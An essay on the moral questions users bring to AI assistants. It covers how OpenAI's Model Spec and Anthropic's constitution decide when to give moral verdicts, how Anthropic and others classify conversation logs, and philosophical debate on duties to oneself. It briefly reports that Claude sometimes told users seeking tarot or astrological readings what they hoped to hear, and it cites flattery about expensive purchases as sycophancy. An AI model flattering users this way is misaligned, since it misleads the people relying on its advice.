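# The Moral Questions People Bring to AI Assistants, and How Many of Them Human Rights Instruments Answer

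## What counts as a moral question, and why human rights enter

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that reply to requests in ordinary language. People use them to write code and summarise documents, and also for advice about their lives. Requests for advice often have a moral side that the user does not mention. A parent asks how to get a four-month-old baby to sleep longer at night. A worker asks how to deal with a manager who keeps moving her deadlines. A user who forgot to send a client some figures asks for a draft apology.

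Each request requires the assistant to choose whose interests come first. Methods for settling a baby differ in how much crying the parent lets pass and how much sleep the parent gives up, so an answer that opens with the method gentlest on the child ranks the child's distress above the parent's exhaustion. The assistant can encourage the worker to object or to keep the peace, and which is good advice depends partly on what she owes the manager and what she may fairly demand. In the apology, the assistant can write "I forgot" or use vaguer wording that protects the user's standing with the client. The assistant makes these choices even if it avoids moral vocabulary, because it still has to put the methods in some order and decide whether the draft includes an admission.

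### Explicit and embedded questions

A request is a moral question if a good answer depends on what someone owes to others or to themselves, whether or not the user uses moral words. A request for help writing an apology therefore counts even if it contains no moral words, but "Is it wrong to start a sentence with 'and'?" does not, because "wrong" there refers to grammar.

The words "or to themselves" are the contestable part of this definition. Some philosophers hold that people cannot owe themselves anything, because whoever is owed a duty can always waive it, and people could therefore release themselves from any duty to themselves. Others reply that people can wrong themselves, for instance by being servile, and cannot simply waive the complaint. Readers who accept the first view will count fewer questions about a user's own life as moral, and the ones they do count will mostly be those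 where someone else depends on the user.

In an explicit moral question, the user asks what is right or what to do, as in "Should I tell my sister that her husband is cheating?" In an embedded moral question, the user asks for help with a task, such as the draft apology, that requires taking a moral view.

Embedded questions are easy to overlook, but a company that builds an assistant ends up settling them. OpenAI does so partly in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several cases from the version of October 2026. In one, a user who mentioned a pregnancy in an earlier conversation wants an email telling colleagues that the restaurant for a meal has to change. The model should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. For a birthday invitation involving Leo, a friend who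 has recently stopped drinking, the model suggests ramen and mini-golf and doesn't mention his sobriety. In a third case, a user wants the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers get an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

None of these users explicitly raised a moral question, yet OpenAI prescribes an answer in every case, such as keeping the confidence or not lying. Sometimes the prescribed answer is that the assistant should not volunteer its moral concerns. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves a reply that supplies the plan and marks as a violation one that begins with ethical questions for the founder. The view that the user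 need not justify the business before getting help with it is also a moral position.

### Prudential, legal and factual questions

A prudential question is about what would serve the user's own interests. Comparing two job offers seems to be a clear example. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the Model Spec includes this case and lets the model weigh the offers by priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them. But if the user wants predictable hours because a disabled father needs someone at home by six, the choice of job also determines what care the father gets, so the question is moral as well as prudential.

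A legal question is about what the law requires or permits. Someone selling their own used car might ask an assistant, "Do I have to tell the buyer that the gearbox slips?" In places where private sellers need not volunteer faults, the legal answer may be no. The seller may have wanted only that answer, but "have to" can also refer to what a decent person would do. An assistant that replies with the law alone is guessing that the seller meant only the legal question.

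Evidence can in principle settle a factual question. Much of a good answer to "Is it safe to leave a nine-year-old at home for an hour?" consists of facts about accidents and the particular child. But how much risk counts as "safe" depends on what risks a parent may take on a child's behalf, which accident statistics cannot settle.

These boundaries are vague, and any count of moral questions depends on where they are drawn, so researchers who count conversations have to set them by rule.

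### Four types

Moral questions fall into four types by whom or what they concern. Personal questions are about one's own life, such as whether to have children or give up a safe career for a risky one. Relational questions are about people one is close to, such as partners, parents, children and friends, and include the question about the sleepless baby. Professional questions are about work, including the worker's quarrel with her manager and the apology to the client. Public questions are about laws, practices and events in the world, such as whether the rich should pay more tax.

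The types overlap. A nurse who asks whether to report a friend on her ward is asking both a relational and a professional question, and a good answer has to address both. Sorting the questions is still useful because the four types differ in who could owe what to whom, which matters a good deal when we consider human rights.

### Why human rights enter

AI developers need to decide which moral questions their assistants should answer with a verdict. An assistant that gave its own verdict on all of them would press one company's views on hundreds of millions of people, but if it never gave one, it would be treating slavery as a matter of taste. OpenAI has used human rights to help decide which questions get a verdict.

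The rule appears in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), under the heading "Assume an objective point of view". The assistant should answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from the best evidence, and chat freely about tastes, such as anchovy ice cream. On moral questions, it should generally present laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". The example is whether euthanasia should be legal, on which people disagree deeply. But on questions about "fundamental human rights violations", such as "Is genocide justified?" and "Should slavery be legal?", the assistant should clearly state that these are wrong.

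OpenAI says the restraint is there because forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. It concedes that the principle may be controversial, since the assistant stays neutral on topics that some people consider morally wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI added that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs between values a model should make.

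The restraint extends to small matters. When a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the approved reply gives the advantages of each, and OpenAI marks a reply that favours the shelter as "overly moralistic". The principle has "user" authority, one of five levels in the Spec, so users can override it with an explicit request and usually get a one-sided case if they want one. The reply can still include some judgement. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply makes the argument and notes that his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions.

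The rule mentions no declaration or treaty, and OpenAI does not define "fundamental" in it. Human rights instruments are the obvious place to look for a definition. These are declarations and treaties that list rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the two Covenants of 1966. The treaties place duties mainly on states, and only indirectly, if at all, on the partners, relatives and colleagues whom users ask about.

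Using these instruments to test which questions deserve a plain verdict is an interpretation of OpenAI's rule, and the Spec offers some support for it. Its "red-line principles", which list uses that OpenAI says it will never allow, include crimes against humanity, war crimes, genocide, torture, human trafficking, forced labour and persecution, all of which international law defines. But "fundamental" may cover only the gravest wrongs. The Universal Declaration also contains a right to periodic holidays with pay, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI wants its assistant to condemn an employer who refuses them as it would a slaveholder. The exception could therefore cover every right on the lists or only a handful of prohibitions. The examples of euthanasia, genocide and slavery do not settle which, and because all three are public questions, they give little guidance on the other three types.

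### Plain answers without a right at stake

In the Spec, OpenAI also wants "straightforward, unambiguous answers", without false neutrality, when a question has no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. For example, the answer to whether tall people should be allowed to play sports is yes. In another example, a user demands a one-word answer to whether it would be okay to misgender one person if that stopped a nuclear war, and the approved answer is "Yes".

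These cases are too easy to show much about where ambiguity begins. The blogger thezvi similarly complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the examples OpenAI added a year later have overdetermined answers, and so don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. Still, the second route matters for everyday questions. A user who asks whether to let a flatmate pay for a window that the user broke is not asking about a fundamental human rights violation, and an assistant could answer no without consulting a treaty. When an instrument doesn't address a question, whether the assistant should be neutral depends on how widely people agree about the answer and on how much agreement OpenAI would require.

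Relational questions have their own section in the Spec, "Respect real-world ties", which the company added on the same date in October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as a measure against isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. In one example, a user writes that they are not sure they like a man anymore and asks whether to break up with him. The Spec marks a reply that begins "Honestly? Yes." as a violation. In the approved reply, the assistant tells the user that only they can decide and asks them to think back to when things started to change.

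The assistant is supposed to hold back on euthanasia to stay neutral among competing public views, but on the break-up because the decision belongs to the user. The second restraint is also formally stronger, because its section has "root" authority, which no user can override. Oddly, the approved reply about the break-up deals only with the user's feelings and not with what the user might owe the man, such as candour, or more if the two have a child. The section is also not neutral throughout. When another user feels like giving up on all their friends, the approved reply warns that this could leave them lonelier and suggests telling the friends how they feel, so OpenAI evidently has a view about friendship that the assistant is supposed to act on.

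### Later versions, and Anthropic's approach

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since October 2025. The December 2025 update introduced principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 update added to the guidance on teenagers and clarified how to handle false premises. OpenAI lists no change to the rule on moral questions in its notes on these two updates, though both also included small unlisted edits.

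The revision of 29 October 2026 went further, reorganising the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae reports that objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the whole "philosophically and practically similar". According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revised framework calls on models to help users make their own decisions, so the stance on the break-up question seems to have become a general one.

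In its note on the revision, which appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI says that the revision "adjusts some behavioral defaults" but does not name them. The rule on moral questions was a behavioral default, so the revision may have changed it. The contrast between euthanasia and slavery was therefore clearly OpenAI's policy as of October 2025, and has probably remained so. The policy is a statement of aims, and according to CNA, OpenAI has admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

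Anthropic draws the line differently, according to whether people disagree rather than whether a right has been violated. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, the company asks the model to give balanced information on contested moral and political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinions. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as they do on the ethics of abortion. The 2023 version relied on rights much more openly. It was a list of principles for choosing between possible replies during training, and Anthropic adapted several of them from the Universal Declaration, including one for choosing the reply most supportive of freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood.

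## How researchers find moral questions in conversation logs

The conversations that AI companies have on record are private and number in the millions, so researchers mostly have a model read them and report aggregate results. These studies count categories that overlap with moral questions, such as requests for personal guidance or emotional support. The size of the overlap depends on a few filters, some only a sentence long.

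Suppose a user writes, "In yesterday's meeting I presented my colleague's idea as my own. Draft an apology to her." The request has a moral question embedded in it, because the assistant must decide whether to include an offer to tell the others at the meeting whose idea it was.

### From conversations to counts

Anthropic analyses conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers draw a random sample of conversations from a fixed period and may keep only those that suit the study. Claude then reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Some facets, such as whether the assistant ever pushed back on the user, have a closed list of answers, which the tool tallies. Others, such as what task the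 user is working on, are open, and Claude answers them in a sentence.

The tool has to group the open answers before anyone can count them. It turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places each sentence in the group, or cluster, whose average embedding is closest to its own. Claude gives every cluster a name and a short description. To protect privacy, the tool merges or drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see the names, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations.

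The privacy rule limits the study of moral questions, because some of the hardest ones are rare. If only a handful of people in a sample ask whether to give a kidney to an estranged brother, their conversations will be grouped into a broader cluster about family or health, or left out.

Researchers also check the results by hand. They cannot read the conversations in the sample, so they use conversations that users shared with Anthropic when sending feedback, and others from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In an early check, Anthropic found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. That check covered only facets about the topic of a conversation, and the company advises against citing it for facets that require a judgement about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Whether a request has a moral side is also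 a matter of judgement, so the 3% figure is weak evidence of how well Claude would identify such requests.

The apology could be left out before any of this happens. The two 2025 studies below drew only on Free and Pro accounts, which individuals open for themselves, so they would miss an apology drafted on an employer's account. People probably write many apologies to colleagues on such accounts.

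### Values shown in replies

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with about 700,000 conversations held between 18 and 25 February 2025. They used a model to classify Claude's replies as relying mainly on facts or requiring significant interpretation, and kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) in the second group. People who checked a sample of the classifications found 94% accurate.

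The researchers then had Claude name the values that each reply showed. They looked for places where the assistant endorsed something the user cared about, raised a new consideration, or framed the user's choices in a particular way. For example, when a user complains that their job doesn't match their role, suggesting that they reshape the job shows "personal agency", and suggesting that they treat it as a chance to learn shows "professional growth". This produced a list of 3,307 distinct values, and human reviewers judged that the values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

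The apology would probably pass the filter, since writing one takes interpretation. The record would then contain labels taken from Claude's draft, such as "accountability" or "professionalism", but not the question of whether the user owes the colleague a public correction. The catalogue is therefore direct evidence of how Claude answers but only indirect evidence of what people ask. It also mixes moral values with the ordinary virtues of good service. The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of the subjective conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), both of which an assistant can show in a routine task such as fixing a spreadsheet.

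Huang and colleagues also recorded 2,483 values held by users, but for privacy reasons they counted only values that users stated outright. In their example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says they want to strengthen family bonds. Claude records "family bonds", but does not infer a concern for poorer relatives from the user's mention of cost. Claude recorded no user value in 54.9% of the conversations. The rule sensibly protects privacy, but it leaves most embedded questions out of the record of user values. The user who wants an apology drafted has stated no value, although the request makes little sense unless they think they did something wrong.

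Even the stated values are easy to misread. The most common was "authenticity", at 3.8%, and the three tasks with the most conversations under that label were creating marketing content, writing fiction and preparing career materials. The label doesn't necessarily mean that people were asking how to be true to themselves.

The study's best evidence about what people ask comes from the links between values and tasks. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately when people asked for relationship advice, and "human agency" when they discussed the ethics of technology. So people bring Claude questions about both relationships and public issues. A chi-square test identified these links by checking whether a value and a task occur together more or less often than they would by chance. It doesn't estimate how many people ask for relationship advice.

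### Emotional support and advice

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges that users enter out of emotional or psychological need. These include interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Of roughly 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025, 131,484 (2.9%) were affective.

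Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reproduces the prompts, so the apology can be traced through them. The researchers first had Claude decide whether the user mainly wanted a piece of content rather than conversation or advice, and discarded the conversation if so. The prompt lists work documents and cover letters as content, and help with a personal letter to a friend as something to keep. An apology to a colleague falls somewhere between the two, and whether it is kept may depend on whether it reads like office correspondence. Anthropic had a good reason to screen out content requests, because many of the conversations in a pilot on WildChat asked for things like advertisements for coaching businesses, which should not count as coaching.

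If the apology request isn't filtered out, Claude next chooses every category that applies to it. "Interpersonal advice" covers guidance on relationships, communication and social skills. But under the prompt's instructions, composing comforting messages for others belongs under "other", and a conversation labelled only "other" is not counted. A bare request for a draft is similar enough to a comforting message that it would probably be excluded too. If the user added "and how do I win back her trust?", it would probably count as interpersonal advice. The researchers also ignored files and attachments, so if a user uploads a screenshot of a quarrel and types "what do I say to this?", the classifier has very little information to use.

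Three people labelled 100 conversations by hand to test the prompts. They agreed with Claude 93.9% of the time on the content screen and 84.3% on the type of conversation. The count of affective conversations could still be well off, because they are rare. If 3,000 conversations in 100,000 were affective, and Claude found them all but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would add 970 false ones, about a quarter of the final count. A check on 100 conversations could hardly detect an error rate of 1%. Claude will also miss some affective conversations, which lowers the count, so it is safest to read the 2.9% as "a few per cent".

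Anthropic also checked whether its categories had missed much. In another sample of 116,015 conversations, Claude separately judged which ones mattered emotionally to the user, and 86% of those also fell into one of the affective categories. The rest were often about medical information, dreams or poetry. But the researchers had already removed content creation from this sample, so the check could not detect any apologies removed with it.

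### Personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the study closest to the subject of moral questions. Researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then identified 37,657 of these (5.9%) as personal guidance, defined as conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives, often with openings like "Should I…?"

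Four domains made up 76% of these conversations. Multiplying each domain's share by 5.9% gives its share of all conversations in the filtered sample.

| Domain | Share of guidance | Approximate number | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 10,200 | 1.6% |
| Professional and career | 26% | 9,800 | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 4,500 | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 4,100 | 0.6% |

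About one conversation in 140 was therefore a request for guidance about a relationship. Because the sample was filtered for unique users, someone who opens thirty chats a week appears to count only once, the same as someone who opens one. If the heaviest users mostly write code, guidance makes up a smaller share of Claude's total traffic than the table shows, although the figures may come closer to showing how common such requests are among users.

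Under this definition, the bare request to write an apology does not count, because the user wants something written and hasn't asked what to do. "Should I apologise to her privately, or correct the record in front of the team?" would count. Anthropic also excluded questions that ask for opinions in general terms, so "Is it wrong to present a colleague's idea as your own?" would not count. The same person could send all three messages about the same wrong.

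### Why the counts differ

The figures of 2.9% in 2025 and 5.9% in 2026 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that people were asking for twice as much advice. Most guidance about money or a change of career involves no emotional exchange, so the 2026 definition includes conversations that the 2025 definition leaves out. The 2025 figure is also a share of all sampled conversations, without the filter for unique users. Anthropic notes that research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also found low rates of emotional engagement with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI found emotional topics to be more common in voice conversations, which Anthropic's own data did not cover. These findings agree about emotional use, but the classifiers for emotional use were not built to find people who ask calmly about their duties.

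A count on public data was much lower. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to find requests for advice among the first messages of 10,000 English WildChat conversations. There were 92, or 0.9%. The model also rated how central each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values was to each request. Schwartz groups these values into four broad families, and a request counted as a value conflict when two central values came from different families. There were 23 such conflicts, a quarter of the requests for advice, although with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%.

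Some of the gap comes from reading only the first message. Many people start with a task and reach the difficult part later. Our user, for example, might ask for a draft and then ask whether to tell the boss. Value conflicts are also an imperfect sign of moral questions. The apology may well involve a conflict between the user's wish to succeed and concern for the colleague. But choosing between a secure job and a year of travel also involves a conflict, between security and excitement, and that choice may concern only the person's own interests.

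*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) searched all of WildChat, about a million conversations, for everyday ethical questions to test whether models mention religion when it is relevant. It looked for requests for advice on matters such as guilt, forgiveness, honesty and family conflict. An advantage of this method is that it starts from moral questions instead of from advice or emotion. But the paper selected these questions as test material, so they can't be used to estimate how often people ask them.

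No figure so far is a reliable upper or lower limit on the number of moral questions. The 5.9% includes prudential questions, such as how to pay off a credit card, but leaves out most embedded questions and every general one, so it includes almost no public questions. The 44% of conversations that Huang and colleagues classed as subjective probably includes most of the moral ones, but also a lot of fiction and marketing.

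### One label per conversation

When a guidance conversation touched on several domains, Anthropic classified it by the most prominent topic. Our user's question about whether to apologise privately or in front of the team would probably go under career. Anthropic's description of its method lists "ethics" as one of the nine domains, but ethics was probably seldom the most prominent topic in a conversation that also touched on another domain. A moral question about someone's own life usually arises in a marriage, a job or a debt, and that setting tends to take up most of the conversation. The ethics label would therefore mostly apply to moral questions that did not clearly belong to another domain.

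It isn't clear how many conversations the ethics domain collected. Anthropic's post says that the nine domains covered 98% of guidance conversations, but gives percentages only for the four largest. Press accounts of the results omit ethics. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) also lists nine domains, but with "consumer" where the post has ethics. *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* (Dogra, 2026) gives the same nine as ThePrint and adds "Other" for the remaining 2%. Anthropic may have changed its categories and left the old list in the text. If ethics ended up in "Other", it accounts for at most 2% of guidance conversations, or about 0.1% of all conversations in the filtered sample. A share that small would reflect the rule about prominent topics as much as what users did, so it wouldn't show that people rarely ask Claude about ethics.

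Giving each conversation a single label loses more information the more often topics overlap. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but that is an average over everything people do with Claude, including writing code. In the 2025 study of emotional support, Claude could assign several categories to one conversation, because Anthropic's human raters had found it hard to agree on a single one. In every category except sexual roleplay, a majority of conversations also counted as personal advice. A conversation about trouble at work, for instance, could include advice on handling a colleague, coaching on how to get promoted, and discussion of burnout. The two estimates use different categories, but together they suggest that topics overlap far more often in personal conversations, where moral questions are likely to come up, than in other conversations.

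Researchers can avoid some of this loss if they group conversations by what the user wants from the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, reports a cluster of conversations in which the AI acted as a moral arbiter of users' lifestyles. Users sought its approval of their spending, drug use, dating and careers, with questions such as "am I doing the right thing". A classifier that sorted by topic would have split these conversations among finance, health, relationships and work.

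But clusters are a poor basis for counting. According to Anthropic, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic into several. The company recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for learning what each category contains. For moral questions, that would mean labeling each request by topic and separately marking, yes or no, whether it has a moral side. The apology could then count as both professional and moral.

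### Facets that force an answer

A facet of that kind needs careful wording. Anthropic warns that when a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even if the conversation contains almost no relevant evidence. In its example, a facet records the user's attitude to running, and a user who asks for book recommendations might be recorded as disliking running because people who read prefer to sit. If researchers asked which moral issue each conversation raises, a request for a roast chicken recipe could be recorded as a conversation about animal welfare, and the count of moral questions would be too high.

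Anthropic's remedy is to offer an explicit "nothing notable" answer, or to filter the conversations with a separate classifier first. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of what people learn from Claude, used both. A screening question kept only conversations in which the user was trying to learn or understand something, which left 175,000 conversations, or 70% of the total. Claude could still answer "No learning detected" for any of these.

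The result depends heavily on how broad the screen is. The 70% result reflects how broad the idea of learning is. A screen for moral questions that admitted any request affecting another person would let through most office email, while one that admitted only users asking what they should do would exclude the apology. Researchers have to choose a point between these, and readers can judge that choice only if the prompt is public, as it is for the 2025 study of emotional support.

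Cluster descriptions also need caution. Anthropic says that they tend to "assume the worst", partly because its prompts encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly. Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". It could easily describe a cluster of people apologising for taking credit as people stealing colleagues' work, so researchers studying what people feel guilty about would instead learn how Claude judged them.

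### Who can check the results

Most of these numbers come from a company studying its own product, a problem Anthropic acknowledged in a post of August 2026. Outside researchers can use either the companies' published analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or public datasets, which lean towards casual use. A company has commercial reasons to measure whether its assistant flatters people, as Anthropic did with its guidance data, but less reason to count how many users ask whether they wronged a colleague.

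The post describes a trial in which three outside groups each designed their own study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The Stanford laboratory found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks. By agreement, Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and material that could aid misuse, and the groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

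This made the research more independent, but Anthropic still chose partners it already knew, ran the analyses on its own servers and paid for them. Before sharing the results, it redacted or removed clusters that covered 4.28% of the conversations in the Stanford study and 3.85% in the Oxford study. It says it redacted only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. These shares are too small to change a headline figure, but the affected clusters could include a rare kind of moral question.

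The outside groups also had trouble testing their facets. They could try them on WildChat, where anyone can compare Claude's answers with the conversations. But Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because people use WildChat more casually and creatively. Anthropic withheld all results from one Oxford facet because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations, and mistakes that look plausible must be hard to catch too.

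Anthropic's studies also miss the questions that teenagers ask about friends and parents, because Claude.ai is open only to adults. Anthropic notes that its users are not a representative sample of the population. It also notes that transcripts show little about why people sought guidance or what they did with it, so the log would not show whether our user ever sent the apology.

Anthropic has released the clusters and tallies from the three outside studies, so anyone can check the arithmetic. It is harder to check whether the categories fit the conversations, because under the tool's privacy rules even Anthropic's staff do not read them.

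## Questions about how to live one's own life

Health, career and money account for nearly two-thirds of the requests for personal guidance in Anthropic's 2026 study. Anthropic's published examples include whether to take a job, whether to move halfway across the world, how much of a medicine to take and what to do about credit card debt. The Diff's *The secret demand map*, a second-hand digest of the study for aspiring founders, adds health questions about test results, chronic conditions, injuries, sleep and calorie counting.

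In the 2025 study of emotional support, Anthropic found that coaching conversations about self-development ranged from job-search strategy to existence and consciousness. Some users came for company because of persistent loneliness or existential dread. Questions of faith are rarer. According to ThePrint, spirituality made up less than 5% of guidance conversations. Some users in these conversations wanted tarot or astrological readings, and Claude sometimes told them what they hoped to hear.

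Many of these questions, such as what to eat before a marathon, are only about what would serve the user best and involve no obligation to anyone. In other cases, it is less clear whether the user owes something to someone.

### Prudence and duty

Suppose a 55-year-old smoker asks whether quitting is still worth it. Most of the answer concerns her own interests, such as how many years she might gain and how unpleasant the first month will be. If she is raising a grandson who has nobody else, she may also owe it to him to stay well. Philosophers call this a self-regarding duty because it concerns how she treats herself, even though she owes it to the boy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, everyone agrees that we might have duties of this kind. Philosophers disagree about whether she could wrong herself by smoking even if she had no grandson.

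The damage to a smoker's health does not show that she is doing something morally wrong. *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended* gives neglect of one's health as an example of conduct that is clearly imprudent but not immoral for that reason alone. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant taught that duties to oneself have nothing to do with well-being or happiness. A Kantian who thinks the smoker is doing wrong therefore needs a different reason, perhaps that she is letting a craving control her life.

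Scholars disagree about whether Kant accepted a duty to promote one's own happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Guyer argues that he ultimately did, while Kahn argues that he did not but should have. Kant doubted that there could be a duty to love oneself because people do so unavoidably. If people do have a duty to promote their own happiness, almost every prudential question is also a moral one, even a question about breakfast, and the distinction between the two is of little use for sorting conversations.

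### What people might owe themselves

On one view, morality consists only of what we owe to others. John Stuart Mill came close to this in *On Liberty*, where he argued that a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family deserves blame for failing the family, not for the extravagance. The view explains why advice about diet feels different from advice about paying debts. It also gives makers of AI assistants a good reason to keep the assistants from moralising about how users live.

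Critics of the view that morality concerns only others object that people seem able to wrong themselves. A user might have friends who mock him, laugh along and run their errands, and ask how to be more useful to the group. Muñoz uses this kind of servility as one example in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* to suggest that we owe ourselves something too. A defender of the view can reply that the user is getting a bad deal, or that his friends are wronging him. Both may be true, but neither explains why it seems right to tell him that he should have more respect for himself.

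The rival view is that people also have duties to themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea appears in ordinary thinking, for instance in the belief that we should stand up for ourselves and make something of our lives. *Duties to Oneself in the Light of African Values* develops such duties from values prominent in the African tradition, so the idea is not only Kantian.

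The standard objection to duties to oneself is that people could waive them. It goes back to a 1959 article by Marcus Singer. If Ann owes herself $5, she can let herself off, and a duty she can drop whenever she likes does not bind her. Wick (1960), in *More About Duties to Oneself*, quotes Singer's conclusion that the idea of a duty to oneself, taken literally, "involves a contradiction".

Defenders can reply that some duties to oneself, including Kant's, still bind a person who tries to waive them. But this reply also allows a philosopher to condemn private choices that wrong nobody else. *Supplement to Obligations to Oneself* (Muñoz, 2022) discusses Kant's condemnation of gay sex as a crime against nature, which left no room to ask whether consenting adults should be free to choose it. An assistant that followed Kant's duties to oneself would lecture people about their private lives.

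Muñoz instead argues that people can release themselves from duties. The dispute then depends largely on whether releasing oneself from a duty differs from simply not doing what it requires, and it often seems to. The man who laughs along may be frightened of losing his friends and despise himself afterwards. He has gone without respect, but he hasn't decided that he can do without it. If he had decided on reflection that the teasing was harmless, he might have nothing left to complain about. Such duties would be fairly weak, since a clear decision ends them, but they would still bind people who have not made one.

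### Three decisions

A user with no dependants wants to leave a secure job at an insurance company to build violins. If morality only concerns others, she can do as she likes once she has worked her notice, and a good answer covers how long her savings would last and how many violin makers earn a living. Kant thought that people have a duty to develop their talents, though with considerable freedom over which ones and how far. On his view, spending her life in a comfortable job that wastes her talent could be a failing. If she can release herself from that duty, it matters whether she would be staying because she prefers the security or because she is afraid to choose. An assistant can ask her which it is without taking sides between these views, because the answer also matters to her happiness.

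Suppose a man asks whether to spend £30,000 on a year of travel when his relatives are counting on the money. This is a moral question on either view. A sister whose college fees he had promised to pay, or a mother with no other income, would have a much stronger claim on him than a cousin who simply hoped for a loan. Traditions also differ on how far such claims go. *Duties to Oneself in the Light of African Values* cites the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who holds that from a characteristically African perspective there is in principle no limit to what a person can be obliged to do for others.

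A duty to himself could count in favour of the trip. If the man has handed over every spare pound for twenty years, he may owe himself some of the money, whereas on the view that morality only concerns others, he is at most permitted to keep it. Anthropic counts it as flattery when Claude calls an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself", and if such flattery persuaded him to go, his relatives would go without the money he spent.

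A woman who no longer believes in God asks whether to leave her church. Her parents would be heartbroken, but that would not mean she had wronged them. If she promised her husband that they would raise their children in the faith, she owes him at least a conversation. Kant would add that she has a duty to be honest with herself. One of his examples of an inner lie is a person who professes belief in a divine judge, without finding that belief in himself, in case it proves useful. On this view, she would be wrong to talk herself into professing a faith she lacks, even if that kept her family happy. A user less sure of her disbelief may also think she owes something to God, and an assistant cannot say whether she does without taking a position on whether God exists.

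An assistant may have reason to resist a request even if the user has no duties to herself. In the 2025 study, Claude frequently pushed back when users wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. Anthropic's own duty not to help people injure themselves is enough to justify the pushback, without assuming that users have a duty to their own bodies.

### Stability against growth

The would-be violin maker's problem is common. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,728 dilemmas posted on four Reddit advice forums. More than half (3,095) came from a forum focused on women, 1,760 from one about careers, 484 from one about friendship and 389 from one focused on men. The researchers took the dilemmas from an existing dataset that describes each as a choice between two options, with the benefits and drawbacks of both.

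OpenAI's GPT-4o then named the main value behind each option in one to four words. For someone torn between moving to a city and staying in a small town, for example, it labelled the options "fulfillment" and "stability". This produced 2,288 distinct values, which the researchers grouped into 175, then 33, and finally four: achievement and impact, benevolence and connection, security and stability, and exploration and growth. Two of the researchers checked 800 of the labels, and both accepted 92% of them. Because they were judging labels the model had already proposed and justified, the check shows that the labels were reasonable, but not that people would have picked the same ones.

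On the careers forum, the most common conflict was between stability and growth, followed by security and self-actualisation. On the other three forums, security most often conflicted with respect, connection or commitment. People with career dilemmas therefore seem to have mostly been weighing two things they wanted for themselves. That makes the choice prudential rather than moral, unless they also have a duty to themselves to grow. The labels don't distinguish these cases, because "self-actualisation" could refer to either a wish or a duty.

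These are forum posts, so they show what people find hard enough to ask strangers about, but they do not measure what people ask chatbots. Few people would post on Reddit about how much sleep they need, but asking an assistant takes seconds. Reducing each post to two options with one value each also makes the dilemmas look simpler than they were, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

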